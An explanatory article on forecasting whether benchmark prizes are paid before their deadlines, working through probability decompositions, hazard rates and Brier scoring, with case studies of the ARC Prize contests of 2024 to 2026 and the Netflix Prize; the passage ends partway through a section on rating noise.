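# Forecasting whether a benchmark prize will be won before its deadline

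## What it takes for a benchmark prize to be claimed in time

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to measure computer systems, usually by the percentage each system solves. For a benchmark prize, an organiser announces a target score, a closing date and a sum of money, and pays the sum to an entrant who reaches the score in time. Offers of this kind are much older than computers. The National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020) includes among its early cases the British Parliament's offer, early in the 18th century, for an instrument that could determine longitude at sea.

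Forecasting a benchmark prize means estimating the probability that the organiser will pay it out by a deadline, such as 31 December for a prize that requires a score of at least 85% on a hidden test. That probability depends only partly on how strong the best systems are. A system may reach 85% in June and the prize may still be unpaid in January, because the system's owner never entered the contest or could not meet its rules.

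### Hidden tests and fixed bars

Organisers hide the test problems because a developer who can see them can train on them or adjust a program until it fits them, and the score then measures preparation for those particular problems. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a yearly contest on abstract visual puzzles, therefore keeps three sets of problems. Anyone can download the public set. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, which means sending the problems to outside companies' servers, and it accepts that some may leak over time. It computes the official score on the private evaluation set, which entrants never see and only a few trusted parties can access.

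Scores on the public leaderboard can differ from the scores that decide the prize. In 2025, ARC Prize showed semi-private scores during the competition but picked the winners on private ones. Some of the difference between two such scores is luck. If a system solves 85% of such problems in the long run, its score on a test of 100 problems has a standard deviation of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or about 3.6 percentage points. A team with 87% on the public leaderboard can therefore miss an 85% threshold on the private test by chance.

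Prizes with a fixed bar and prizes without one often appear in the same contest. Schroeder (2004), in *The Application and Administration of Inducement Prizes in Technology*, distinguished "objective-specific" prizes, which a sponsor awards only for a stated breakthrough, from "competition" prizes, which go to the best entry. Plainer names for these are threshold prizes and guaranteed prizes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* has both. It offers $700,000 to the first eligible agent to score 100%, which carries over to the next year if no agent does, and $75,000 for the top scores, which it lists as guaranteed.

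With a guaranteed prize, the only real uncertainty is who gets it, but a threshold prize can go unpaid however many people try. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered and that the best private score was 24%, when the threshold was 85%. Forecasters can therefore conclude little from a report that somebody "won" a contest, or from a large total for its prize pool, until they know which kind of prize it refers to.

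### Three factors

For the organiser to pay a threshold prize in time, some system has to reach the bar, an eligible entrant has to be behind such a system, and the organiser has to confirm the result and pay. Each of these events contains the next, so the probability splits exactly into a product:

P(paid in time) = P(reach) × P(eligible, given reach) × P(award, given an eligible pass)

"Reach" covers any system, including frontier models. These are the strongest AI models of their time, and their developers usually keep them closed and run them on their own servers. A forecaster can estimate reach from published scores and how fast they are improving.

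An eligible entry meets the contest's rules on openness, computing power, internet access and registration. These rules can exclude the first systems to reach the required score. ARC Prize's 2026 rules prohibit internet access during evaluation, which excludes every model that runs only on its maker's servers. They also require teams to publish their code before they learn their official score, which a company with a valuable method may decline to do. The best system can score much higher than the best eligible one. According to the background to the Manifold prediction-market question *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?*, a high-compute run of OpenAI's o3-preview model scored roughly 75–88% on the older version of the puzzles, while open-source solvers had stalled near 53%. Such a gap can close quickly when someone releases a strong open-weight model (one whose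 parameters anyone can download and run), so the eligibility factor depends partly on decisions by companies that never enter the contest.

Awarding the prize is mostly a formality, but ARC Prize keeps sole discretion over its awards, and in 2026 it left a month between the last day for entries, 2 November, and the results on 4 December. A slower organiser might not award the prize for a good result until the following year.

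The award factor also depends on the resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a forecasting question ends as yes or no, such as "yes if the organiser's results page lists an eligible private score of at least 85% by 31 December". Loose wording makes Manifold's question ambiguous. It is about the "Grand Prize", which its background text ties to the 85% bar. But ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the rules page for 2026, calls the money for reaching 85% the "Bonus Prize" and gives the "Grand Prize" to the best write-up of a solution. Under those rules, somebody could win the Grand Prize in a year when no team came near 85%. Four teams passed 85% that year, and the winners' press release, Gerer (2026), *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, also described 85% as the hurdle for the Grand Prize.

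The criteria should also specify whose measurement counts. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI made this claim after running the test with its own software settings. The same model scored 7.8% in the official set-up.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 90% chance that some system reaches 85% before entries close, a 50% chance that an eligible entrant does so if any system does, and a 95% chance that the organiser then confirms and pays in time under the right name. The chance that the prize is claimed in time is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.95 ≈ 0.43.

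In the table, one factor varies at a time over a range that a reasonable person might defend, while the other two stay at their central values.

| Factor | Central value | Range | Resulting chance of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.98 | 0.38 to 0.47 |
| Eligible | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.26 to 0.60 |
| Award | 0.95 | 0.85 to 0.99 | 0.38 to 0.45 |

Eligibility affects the answer most, partly because the forecaster knows least about it, so its range is widest. It is also the smallest of the three factors, so a change in it is multiplied by the two larger ones. One extra point on eligibility adds 0.855 of a point to the answer, compared with 0.475 for reach and 0.45 for award. In this example, another week studying frontier scores would be largely wasted, and would be better spent on the rules, the hardware limits and the open-weight models that entrants can use.

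Forecasters can make two mistakes with this split. One is to forget that the later factors are conditional. In this example, the overall chance that an eligible entrant passes the bar is 0.45. A forecaster who estimates that figure directly and then multiplies it by 0.9 for reach has counted the same obstacle twice. The other mistake is to lower every factor a little out of caution. Cutting each by a tenth lowers the answer from 0.43 to 0.31, a much larger reduction than the forecaster intended.

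### Learning from earlier prizes

Another way to estimate the probability is to ignore the details of the prize and look at how similar offers ended. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to learn from, such as "AI contests with a fixed accuracy bar and a deadline within two years". The base rate is the share of that class in which the event happened. If organisers paid three out of ten such prizes, the base rate is 30%.

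The base rate depends heavily on which past prizes the forecaster counts, and there is no neutral way to choose them. Barbara Kowatsch, a former European Commission official, said at the National Academies' workshop that the Commission had run 24 inducement prizes since 2012. To use these as a reference class, a forecaster would first have to separate prizes for reaching a threshold from prizes for the best entry. One of the Commission's tests for whether to use a prize was also whether entrants could reach the goal within a reasonable time. Sponsors who screen for achievable goals should see more wins than a sponsor who sets a goal to show how far away it is, so a base rate from one group would be misleading for the other.

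A base rate also needs adjusting for the time left, since a prize is less likely to be won in a month than in a year. The hazard rate, λ, is the chance per unit of time that somebody wins a prize that is still unclaimed. A simple estimate divides the number of wins by the total years the prizes were open. Four wins in ten prize-years give a rate of 0.4 per year, though the figure is rough with so few cases. At that rate, an open prize has about a 0.8% chance of being won in any given week.

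If the hazard rate stays constant, the chance of a win within a time T is

P = 1 − exp(−λT)

This follows from dividing T into n equal intervals. The chance of a win in each interval is about λT/n, so the chance that the prize is still unclaimed at the end is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−λT) as n grows. With λ = 0.4 per year and half a year left, P = 1 − exp(−0.2) = 0.18. Over a full year, the same rate gives 0.33, which is less than 0.4 because the prize can be won only once.

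The formula fits benchmark contests badly in at least two ways. One is that it gives a prize unclaimed for nine months the same chance of being won on a given day as when it opened, whereas benchmark scores tend to climb. When the hazard changes over time, the hazard summed over the remaining time replaces λT. If the rate is 0.2 per year in the first half of a year and 0.6 in the second, the chance over the whole year is 0.33, the same as with a constant rate of 0.4. But if the prize is still open halfway through the year, the chance is 0.26, compared with 0.18 under the constant rate.

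The other problem is choosing T, the time left to win. If entries close on 2 November, no one can win through new work after that day, even though the question runs to 31 December. On 1 October, a forecaster using a rate of 0.4 a year gets a probability of 9.5% if T is three months, but 3.4% if T is the 32 days entrants have left.

A hazard rate calculated from prizes that organisers paid already accounts for eligibility and award, so it estimates the whole product and can be used to check the first estimate. Using it as the reach factor would count eligibility and award twice.

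### Why a deadline changes the question

The chance that a prize will be won before its deadline depends on how widely the possible arrival dates for the capability are spread, as well as on the expected date. Suppose two people both put even odds on some system passing 85% within 18 months. One assumes a constant hazard, which implies a 37% chance within the first 12 months. The other is more confident about the date and assumes a normal distribution with a standard deviation of three months, which implies a chance of about 2%. Their estimates for a prize that closes in a year therefore differ by a factor of about sixteen.

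Missing the deadline by a month also counts the same as missing it by years. The X Prize offered $10 million for a private crewed spaceflight, and Schroeder described how its foundation covered the purse with an insurance policy that expired in January 2005. The foundation and the insurer had a consultant estimate the odds of a win by then, and they based the premium on that estimate. With invented odds of 10%, the break-even premium would be $1 million, and with 20% it would be $2 million. If the first successful flight had come in February 2005, it would have proved the same capability, but the insurer would have owed nothing.

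Deadlines also affect how hard teams work, and so whether the prize is won in time. David Anderman, a former prize administrator whom Schroeder consulted, thought a deadline was essential for getting complacent teams to work harder, and several X Prize teams were hurrying to launch before the prize's insurance policy expired. Too short a deadline reduces effort and may keep teams from entering at all. Organisers can also extend the deadline, as they did for the Orteig Prize for flying the Atlantic and the CATS Prize for cheap access to space. An extension keeps the prize open, but a forecasting question that specifies the original deadline still resolves as no if nobody has won by then.

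A paid prize does not prove that AI systems have the broader capability, because a program built for one kind of puzzle may meet the prize's requirements and be good for little else. Forecasters should count such a program as a success when predicting whether the prize will be won, but probably not when predicting general ability.

### Scoring the forecast afterwards

The outcome of one prize cannot prove a forecast of 0.43 right or wrong. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, if a calibrated forecaster gives 30% to each of twenty questions, about six will resolve yes. Calibration alone is not much of an achievement, because anyone who knows the true base rate can be calibrated by giving it as the forecast for every prize.

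The Brier score also rewards telling likely cases from unlikely ones. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. A forecast of 0.43 scores (0.43 − 1)² = 0.32 if the organiser pays and 0.43² = 0.18 if not, while a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. If the true chance is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q, so forecasters have no reason to exaggerate.

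The score on a single prize forecast depends more on luck than on skill. Suppose one forecaster gives the true probability, 0.43, and a rival gives 0.60. The rival's expected Brier score is worse by 0.17², or about 0.03, but the rival still scores better if the organiser awards the prize. It would take roughly 135 independent questions of this kind for the expected gap to reach two standard errors above zero. Benchmark prizes are far too rare for that, so any test of a forecaster's skill must also use other questions.

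## The ARC Prize, unclaimed in 2024 and 2025 and won in 2026

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to test how efficiently a system learns to solve unfamiliar problems. In 2024, ARC Prize began offering money for a score of 85%. The best entrant finished about 30 points short that year and 61 points short in 2025, when the puzzles were harder. In 2026, four teams reached 85%. The 2025 and 2026 contests used the same kind of puzzle and apparently the same hardware, so comparing them gives a fairly clean measure of how quickly eligible entrants can catch up with frontier models.

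### The puzzles

The solver of an ARC puzzle sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each with a "before" and an "after". The solver has to work out the rule that turns one into the other, then apply it to a new grid. A simple rule might be to fill every closed outline with yellow. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

ARC puzzles are awkward for both of the main approaches to AI, as Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. No two puzzles share a rule, so programmers cannot write the rules into the software in advance. Neural networks normally learn from very large numbers of examples, but each puzzle has only two to six. The rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as counting, movement and sameness.

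ARC Prize calls the original puzzles ARC-AGI-1. In 2025 it introduced ARC-AGI-2, which keeps the format but leaves out puzzles that a program can solve by trying huge numbers of simple rules. A typical ARC-AGI-2 puzzle combines two or more rules. The solver may have to apply steps that depend on one another, or interpret a symbol whose meaning is specific to that puzzle. According to the *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), each puzzle in the evaluation sets was solved by at least two people within two attempts.

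### What an entrant has to do

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, runs the competition. Entrants upload a program, and Kaggle runs it on the hidden puzzles without internet access. In 2025 and 2026 the program had at most 12 hours on four Nvidia L4 graphics processors with 24 gigabytes of memory each. A run covers 240 puzzles, 120 for the live leaderboard and 120 for the final ranking, so the program has three minutes per puzzle on average. It may submit two answers for each test grid.

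To win the ARC Prize, entrants must also release their own code under a licence that puts almost no conditions on its use. Any outside code they build on must at least have an open-source licence that permits sharing. An entrant can therefore build on an open-weight model if its licence allows this.

### From 20% to 55%, then back to 24%

The winner of the first large contest, held on Kaggle in 2020, scored 20% using program synthesis, in which software assembles short programs from a set of grid operations and keeps those that reproduce the examples. According to *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that introduced the harder puzzles, the best score had risen only to around 34% by early 2024, even though developers had by then scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold. Extending a straight line through those two scores would have put 85% more than a decade away.

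The 2024 contest broke that trend within months. ARC Prize (2024) reported that 1,430 teams took part and that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the competition. MindsAI achieved the top score but chose not to publish its solution, so it could not win a prize, and first place went to the ARChitects, with 53.5%. The publication rule did not affect the outcome of the prize for reaching 85%, because neither team came near that score.

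The ARChitects had trained a language model to write out grids as text. For each new puzzle, their program trained the model again on that puzzle's own examples, a technique called test-time training. The program then generated several candidate answers and ranked them by the probability the model gave them across rotated, reflected or recoloured versions of the grids. The following year's winner was also based on test-time training.

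In 2025 ARC Prize kept the 85% threshold but switched to ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues reported that the best private score was 24%, with computing costs of $0.20 per puzzle. The number of teams hardly changed. The winning team, NVARC, came from Nvidia and used a small model with about 4 billion parameters. According to Nvidia, methods that have a model reason at length before answering did not fit within Kaggle's time limit.

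| Contest | Puzzles | Teams | Best eligible score | Hardware for a 12-hour run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 1,430 | 53.5% | one P100 processor |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 1,455 | 24% | four L4 processors |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 3,543 | 91.25% | four L4 processors |

The puzzles were harder in 2025, so the fall from 53.5% to 24% does not mean that entrants got worse. ARC Prize had carried over the unclaimed offer and still required the same percentage to win, but the new puzzles made that percentage much harder to reach. A forecaster therefore could not treat the 2025 prize as the second year of the 2024 one.

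### Four teams above 85%

ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on 4 December. According to the winners' press release, Yi-Chia Chen came first among 3,543 teams with 91.25%. She entered with the Fields Model Initiative, a non-profit Austrian project founded to build open models for mathematics and science. Three other teams passed 85%.

These figures come from the winners, who have an interest in them, but the score is possible under the contest's scoring. On 120 puzzles, 91.25% is 109.5 correct answers, and half-points arise because some puzzles have two test grids. At 85% accuracy, the standard deviation on 120 puzzles is about 3.3 points, so luck could easily explain a score of 86% but probably not one 6.25 points above the 85% bar.

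### How far entrants trailed frontier models

In May 2025 the best frontier score on ARC-AGI-2 was 3.0%. That September, Berman reported in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that a program that repeatedly revised instructions written in plain English had scored 29.4%, against a previous best of 25%. By the end of the year, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% at a cost of $2.20 per puzzle (ARC Prize, 2025). NVARC's winning entry had cost about an eleventh as much per puzzle.

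Scores then climbed quickly. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported that a startup called Poetiq reached 75% in December 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Poetiq used the public puzzles, so its score can't be fairly compared with scores on hidden ones. The best frontier score was 84.6% in February 2026 and 92.5% in July. More than one company's models passed 90%. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol above 90% at a negligible cost per puzzle, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gave 90.4% for Anthropic's model.

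Entries for the 2026 contest closed on 2 November. That was about four months after July, when frontier models were clearly above the prize threshold, and a little under nine months after February, when a frontier system missed it by less than half a point. Both figures are upper limits on how far eligible entrants lagged behind frontier systems, because the successful teams may have reached their scores well before entries closed.

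The delay looks shorter at lower scores. Frontier systems had reached 25% by September 2025, and the best contest entry scored 24% when that year's competition ended on 3 November. But two observations on one benchmark are weak evidence for a general rule, and the 2024 contest fits neither of them. ARC Prize ran a second leaderboard that year for systems that could use frontier models and about 1,000 times as much computing power, and found that for most of the year scores on it stayed close to those in the contest.

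The gap opened in December 2024, when models that reason at length before answering arrived. According to Berman, o3-preview's 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 cost about $200 per puzzle. No one knows how long contest entrants would have needed to catch up under the contest's limits, because ARC Prize moved the competition to ARC-AGI-2 three months later. This is a censored case for a forecaster, who knows only that the delay was longer than three months.

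### The computing limit did not change

The rise from 24% to 91% does not seem to have been caused by a larger compute allowance. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026), who made 189 scored runs, describe the 2026 limit as four L4 GPUs for 12 hours and report that the 2025 winner scored 24.03% under the same budget. *ARCANA* (2026) and *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) state the same limit.

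ARC Prize made a stronger processor, the RTX Pro 6000, available in 2026, but its documentation describes the processor's use in the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest, in which programs play unfamiliar games. If entrants to the ARC-AGI-2 contest had been able to use it, they could have run larger models faster, and part of the improvement would have been due to the organiser's hardware. Based on the three papers, the comparison between 2025 and 2026 remains valid. The comparison with 2024 is weak because entrants then had a single older processor and easier puzzles.

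### Better models, and ways to make them fit

Nguyen and Trinh entered the 2026 contest and documented three different models in enough detail to show roughly how much each change affected the score. All their scores are from the semi-private puzzles.

They began with NVARC's 4-billion-parameter model. It handles each puzzle as follows:

1. It trains on 128 altered copies of the puzzle's examples, with the grids rotated, reflected or recoloured.
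2. It looks at each test grid in 16 such versions and writes out possible answers cell by cell, dropping any whose probability falls below 0.2.
3. It scores the surviving answers again on eight fresh versions and submits the best two.

As released, this system averaged 28.96% over four runs. Further training on 1,920 real puzzles and better scheduling of the four processors brought the average to 33.06%. The pair also put considerable effort into building 95,993 artificial puzzles, but found that training on them did not help.

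Others who refined the 2025 approach got similar scores. Case and Danger combined NVARC's system with a solver that contains no neural network and got 31.53% on Kaggle's leaderboard. *ARCANA*, a system with only 48 million parameters, reached 32.5% in its developers' own tests. A forecaster judging by these results would have concluded that 85% was years away.

The larger gains came from open-weight models that reason before they answer. Nguyen and Trinh's second model was Qwen3.8-27B, with 27 billion parameters. It wrote out its reasoning in tokens, each a word or part of a word. On the contest's hardware it could generate about 490 tokens per second, or 21 million in 12 hours. That allowed about 62,000 tokens for each of the roughly 340 test grids, enough for only one long attempt at each.

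The model's first score was 26.81%, below that of the much smaller NVARC system. In tests on the public puzzles, half of its attempts hit the token limit before the model finished reasoning, and the answers the software then forced were right only 8% of the time. Attempts that ended naturally were right between 42% and 86% of the time, depending on their length. Raising the limit did not solve the problem, because the program ran out of time and left some grids unanswered. With a limit of 88,000 tokens for every grid, the score fell to 18.89%.

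Nguyen and Trinh raised the score to 44.03% and attribute most of the gain to using the 12 hours better. Their software made a long first attempt at every grid before starting any second attempts. After each answer, the model also wrote a short program for the rule it had found, and the software checked whether that program reproduced the puzzle's examples. They attribute less of the gain to training the model on 1,036 of its own correct solutions. ARC Prize had measured the unmodified model at 42.4% with no time limit, so they had roughly matched that performance under contest conditions.

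Their best result came from a third model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters but is fast for its size because it uses only 6 billion of them for any one token. The model consists largely of specialised parts called experts, which took up so much memory that little was left for the text of the reasoning in progress. Nguyen and Trinh removed the experts that mattered least for these puzzles, reducing the number in each layer from 512 to 296. With some other savings, this made room for 3.6 times as much text, and the score rose to 56.67%.

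Their three models account for the rise from 24% to about 57%, roughly half of the total. The remaining 35 points separate a capable, well-documented entry from the winning one. The winners' press release gives little detail on how Chen's system gained those points, beyond noting that it ran offline on open-source AI and inferred each rule from a few examples. She and Frieder have published a paper and the code.

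The method involved may have been a kind of "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly checks and improves its own answer. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize had predicted that such loops would push scores up in 2026. In February Imbue (2026), an AI company, reported that one such method multiplied the score of the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 by 2.8. The same method reached 95% with Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro, so most of it did not depend on any one model.

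Four teams passed in the same year, after none had come close in the two before. This also suggests a shared cause, since four teams are unlikely to have had separate insights within the same few months. New open-weight models are the obvious candidate, because they became available to every entrant at once. Teams may also have learnt from one another's published code, and more than twice as many entered as in 2025.

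Forecasters could see little of this in the written record. Nguyen and Trinh's paper dates from November 2026, the month entries closed, and its best score is 28 points below the prize threshold. A forecaster who relied on papers would have put the chance of a win very low. Kaggle's live leaderboard was the better guide because it showed every team's semi-private score during the contest.

### What "Grand Prize" meant, and who received what

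In 2025 the Grand Prize was for reaching 85%, and the rules would have split it among up to five teams that did so. ARC Prize changed these terms twice in 2026 but kept the total for the ARC-AGI-2 contest at $700,000.

| Purpose | Rules in March 2026 | Rules in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | $500,000, of which $425,000 for first place | $275,000, of which $75,000 for first place |
| Best write-up of a solution | none | $275,000 |
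| First eligible entry at 85% | $200,000 | $150,000 |

In March, ARC Prize said the grand prize would go to the top score, whatever it was, because this would be the last official Kaggle contest to use ARC-AGI-2. First place also depended on an interview and on the type of solution. By June, ARC Prize was using the name "grand prize" for the best write-up award, which it would judge on six criteria, each scored from 0 to 5.

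Under both sets of 2026 rules, the Grand Prize was effectively guaranteed to be awarded, and only the bonus required reaching a threshold.

It is less clear how the money was divided. The press release says that Chen won the main prize and received $442,500 in total, but it doesn't break down that figure. It also says she came second in the ARC-AGI-3 contest, so the total probably includes prize money from that contest. Under the June rules, first place, the write-up prize and the bonus add up to $500,000, so she cannot have received all three in full.

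She most likely received the first-place award and the write-up prize, which total $350,000. That leaves $92,500 for her ARC-AGI-3 result, any paper award, and any share of the bonus. If ARC Prize split the bonus equally among the four teams, as it did in 2025, each would have received $37,500, which would explain the odd $2,500 in her total. But ARC Prize's *Paper Prize* also had a discretionary pool of $375,000, and an award from that pool could explain the $2,500 too.

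The other possibility is that she won first place and the whole bonus, $225,000 in all, and somebody else won the write-up prize. She would then have needed another $217,500 from the other contests. The guaranteed awards for top scores in ARC-AGI-3 totaled only $75,000 for all winners combined, so most of that money would have had to come from papers or the contest's interim prizes. This is possible, but it fits badly with the claim that she won the main prize, unless the press release used that name for the bonus. Its description of 85% as the Grand Prize hurdle might suggest that it did.

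## The Netflix Prize and the Heritage Health Prize

At least two people had solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, so entrants knew that a score of 85% was possible. Entrants in a contest to predict human behaviour can't be sure the target is reachable, because some behaviour may be unpredictable from any data. Netflix, then a DVD-rental company, ran such a contest and paid the $1 million prize in 2009, two years before it could first have cancelled. Heritage Provider Network, a US healthcare company, offered $3 million in 2011, but no team had met its accuracy threshold when the competition ended after two years.

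### What Netflix asked for

Netflix wanted to predict how many stars, from one to five, a customer would give a film. It released about 100 million ratings by 480,189 customers and asked entrants to predict another 2.8 million that it kept hidden. It measured accuracy by root-mean-square error (RMSE):

RMSE = √( Σ(predicted − actual)² / n )

Here n is the number of ratings. Squaring the errors gives large misses more weight. A system that is off by 0, 1 and 2 stars on three films has an RMSE of √(5/3), or about 1.29, although its average miss is one star.

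Entrants were competing over a narrow range. The blogger Slee (2007) noted that a program that predicts each film's average rating gets an RMSE of 1.0540. Netflix's own system, Cinematch, scored 0.9525. In its contest rules, Netflix (2006) required an error 10% lower than Cinematch's, or 0.8572. It called this "pretty tough" but thought there was a good chance someone would manage it.

Netflix split the hidden ratings at random into two halves. It showed teams their scores on the "quiz" half and used the "test" half to decide the prize. Cinematch did slightly better on the quiz half, so a 10% improvement there required an RMSE of 0.8563. Because each half had about 1.4 million ratings, quiz scores predicted test scores well. The winners finished with an improvement of 10.09% on the quiz half and 10.06% on the test half.

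The Netflix Prize had no fixed closing date, but Netflix could not cancel it before 2 October 2011. Each year Netflix also offered the leading team a $50,000 progress prize if that team had cut the previous winner's error by at least 1%. Winners had to publish their methods, so rivals could start from the previous year's best system.

### Fast gains, then slow ones

According to Slee, the leaders reached a 5% improvement within a month and 6% a month later. They needed about five more months to reach 7%, and by July 2007 the best improvement had been stuck at 7.8% for a month. Slee thought it was unclear whether anyone could win. Researchers at AT&T won the first progress prize with 8.43%, according to Slashdot's *Close but no Cigar for Netflix Recommender System*. A year later the same researchers, now working with two Austrians, won the second with 9.44%, according to KDnuggets' *Netflix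 Progress Prize 2008 awarded to team BellKor in BigChaos* (2008).

Outside observers were pessimistic by then. In *Getting to Know You*, an episode of the radio programme On the Media, the journalist Clive Thompson compared the contest to a mountain that got steeper as the teams climbed. He did not expect anyone to reach 10% soon. But he also said the teams had taken about a year to reach 7%, when they had passed 8% in that time. A forecaster relying on his account would have thought the slowdown was worse than it was.

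Thompson also said that the cult comedy *Napoleon Dynamite* was generating 15% of the errors. That cannot be true of the total error. Slee's *Netflix Prize* (2009) counted 116,362 ratings of the film in the data and found that even the winning system predicted its ratings poorly, with an RMSE of 1.19. If the film was as common among the hidden ratings, it accounted for only about 0.2% of the squared error. Thompson's figure makes more sense as a share of the improvement still needed to reach 10%, which was about 1.2% of the squared error in October 2008.

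### Two projections from October 2008

A forecaster in October 2008 had two yearly results, 8.43% and 9.44%. The second year had added 1.01 percentage points, and 0.56 points remained.

A straight-line projection assumes the teams keep gaining 1.01 points a year. They would need 0.56/1.01 ≈ 0.55 years, which puts the win in late April 2009. The first team passed 10% on the leaderboard on 26 June, about nine weeks later than projected.

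The alternative is to assume that the gains keep shrinking. The second year's gain was 1.01/8.43 ≈ 0.12 times the first year's. If every later gain is also 0.12 times the one before, the future gains form a geometric series:

1.01 × (0.12 + 0.12² + 0.12³ + …) = 1.01 × 0.12 / (1 − 0.12) ≈ 0.14

The improvement then levels off at about 9.6%, and nobody ever wins.

Netflix had to keep the contest open for three more years, so a gain of 0.19 points a year, less than a fifth of the latest rate, would have been enough. The forecast therefore depended almost entirely on whether improvement had a ceiling below 10%. Someone who put the chance of such a ceiling at 30% should have put the chance of a win by October 2011 at nearly 70%.

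The first-year scores were some evidence against the geometric projection. The table compares them with that curve and with another that also passes through both yearly results but assumes that the improvement rises by 1.01 points each time the contest's age doubles.

| Time since launch | Best improvement | Geometric decay | Equal gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
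| 2 months | 6% | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| 7 months | 7% | 6.8% | 7.6% |
| 9 months | 7.8% | 7.6% | 8.0% |

The geometric curve badly underestimates the early scores. The doubling curve fits them much better and reaches 10% in September 2009. It cannot hold forever, since it would eventually pass 100%, and finding a curve that fits a few rough dates is easy. But the doubling curve shows that progress can keep slowing and still reach 10%.

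A forecaster could fix the geometric curve by leaving out the rapid initial progress. If the curve starts from the 5% mark at one month, the ceiling rises to about 9.8%, and if it starts from 6% at two months, the ceiling is about 9.9%. All three versions predict that nobody wins, but the ceiling varies by 0.3 points depending on the starting date, and the last version misses the target by only 0.1 points, so the curve doesn't justify near-certainty.

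For most of the following spring, the geometric projection looked better. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* (Sill, 2010), an account by a member of the team that finished second, gives the leading score in February 2009 as 0.8598. Two teams later tied at 0.8596, an improvement of 9.65%. The straight-line projection put them at 10% by late April. They passed 10% in June in one jump of about 0.4 points, so the straight-line projection came close to the right date but did not predict the jump.

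### Merging teams and blending models

The jump came when BellKor in BigChaos, the team that had won in 2008, merged with Pragmatic Theory, two engineers from Quebec who worked on the problem in their spare time. The combined team scored 0.8558 on the quiz half.

Combining two systems helps when they make different mistakes. Suppose two systems have the same RMSE, e, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. If the errors average zero, the average of their predictions has an RMSE of

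e × √( (1 + ρ) / 2 )

If ρ is 1, the systems make identical errors and averaging doesn't improve the score. For two systems at 0.8596, averaging reaches the target of 0.8563 if ρ is below about 0.985. A correlation of 0.982 gives roughly the merged team's score. The systems therefore needed to differ only slightly, although the real blend was more elaborate than an average and both teams had improved a little more before they merged.

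By October 2008, there was evidence that teams could improve their scores by merging. *The Million Dollar Programming Prize* (Bell, Bennett and colleagues, 2009) recounts that, in the race for the first progress prize, the teams in fifth and sixth place merged and jumped to second. The leaders' two remaining serious rivals then merged and drew level with them. The winning score in 2008 also came from blending two teams' results, according to *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Prize 2008* (Töscher and Jahrer, 2008). A projection from each team's own progress would have missed these gains.

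Teams also had a growing financial reason to merge. The next progress prize required an error 1% below 0.8616, or about 0.8530, which was harder to reach than the grand prize target. After October 2008 the $1 million was effectively the only money left to win, and half of it was better than a good chance of finishing second and winning nothing. Sill's team had a standing offer to share most of any winnings with newcomers in proportion to how much each improved the team's score.

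The same principle applied to models within each team. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) reports that the 2007 winners blended 107 prediction methods and the 2009 winners at least 800. A weak model could still improve the blend if it captured a pattern the other models did not. Sill's favourite example was a model that used only the day of the week, because customers gave slightly lower ratings on Mondays.

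The winners had also found new patterns in the data. *Creativity Helps Influence Prediction Precision*, a commentary on work by the AT&T team's Yehuda Koren, credits him with large gains from modelling how ratings change over time. Pragmatic Theory noticed that customers who rated dozens of films in one day had probably seen most of them long before. Some films were rated higher in these sessions, and others were rated higher when customers had just watched them. Such discoveries gave forecasters a reason to doubt that all the useful patterns in the data had been found.

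The June score opened a final 30-day period for all teams. Many of the remaining contenders, about 30 people, combined as The Ensemble and took the lead on the leaderboard with a day to go. On the hidden half, The Ensemble and BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos both scored 0.8567 to the four decimal places that counted. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because it had submitted 20 minutes earlier.

Netflix said its judges then needed several weeks to validate the winning entry, and it announced the result on 21 September. A forecasting question about whether Netflix would award the prize by the end of August would have resolved no, even though a team had first passed 10% two months earlier.

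### The limit set by noise

People do not rate films consistently. The same customer might give a film three stars on one evening and four on another, and several members of a household may share an account. No system can predict the part of a rating that comes from this inconsistency.

The limit follows from a short calculation. Let each rating be t + ε, where t is the part that the best possible system could predict and ε is random noise with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. For any prediction p made without knowledge of the noise,

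average of (t + ε − p)² = average of (t − p)² + σ²

Even a perfect system, with p equal to t, therefore has an RMSE of σ.

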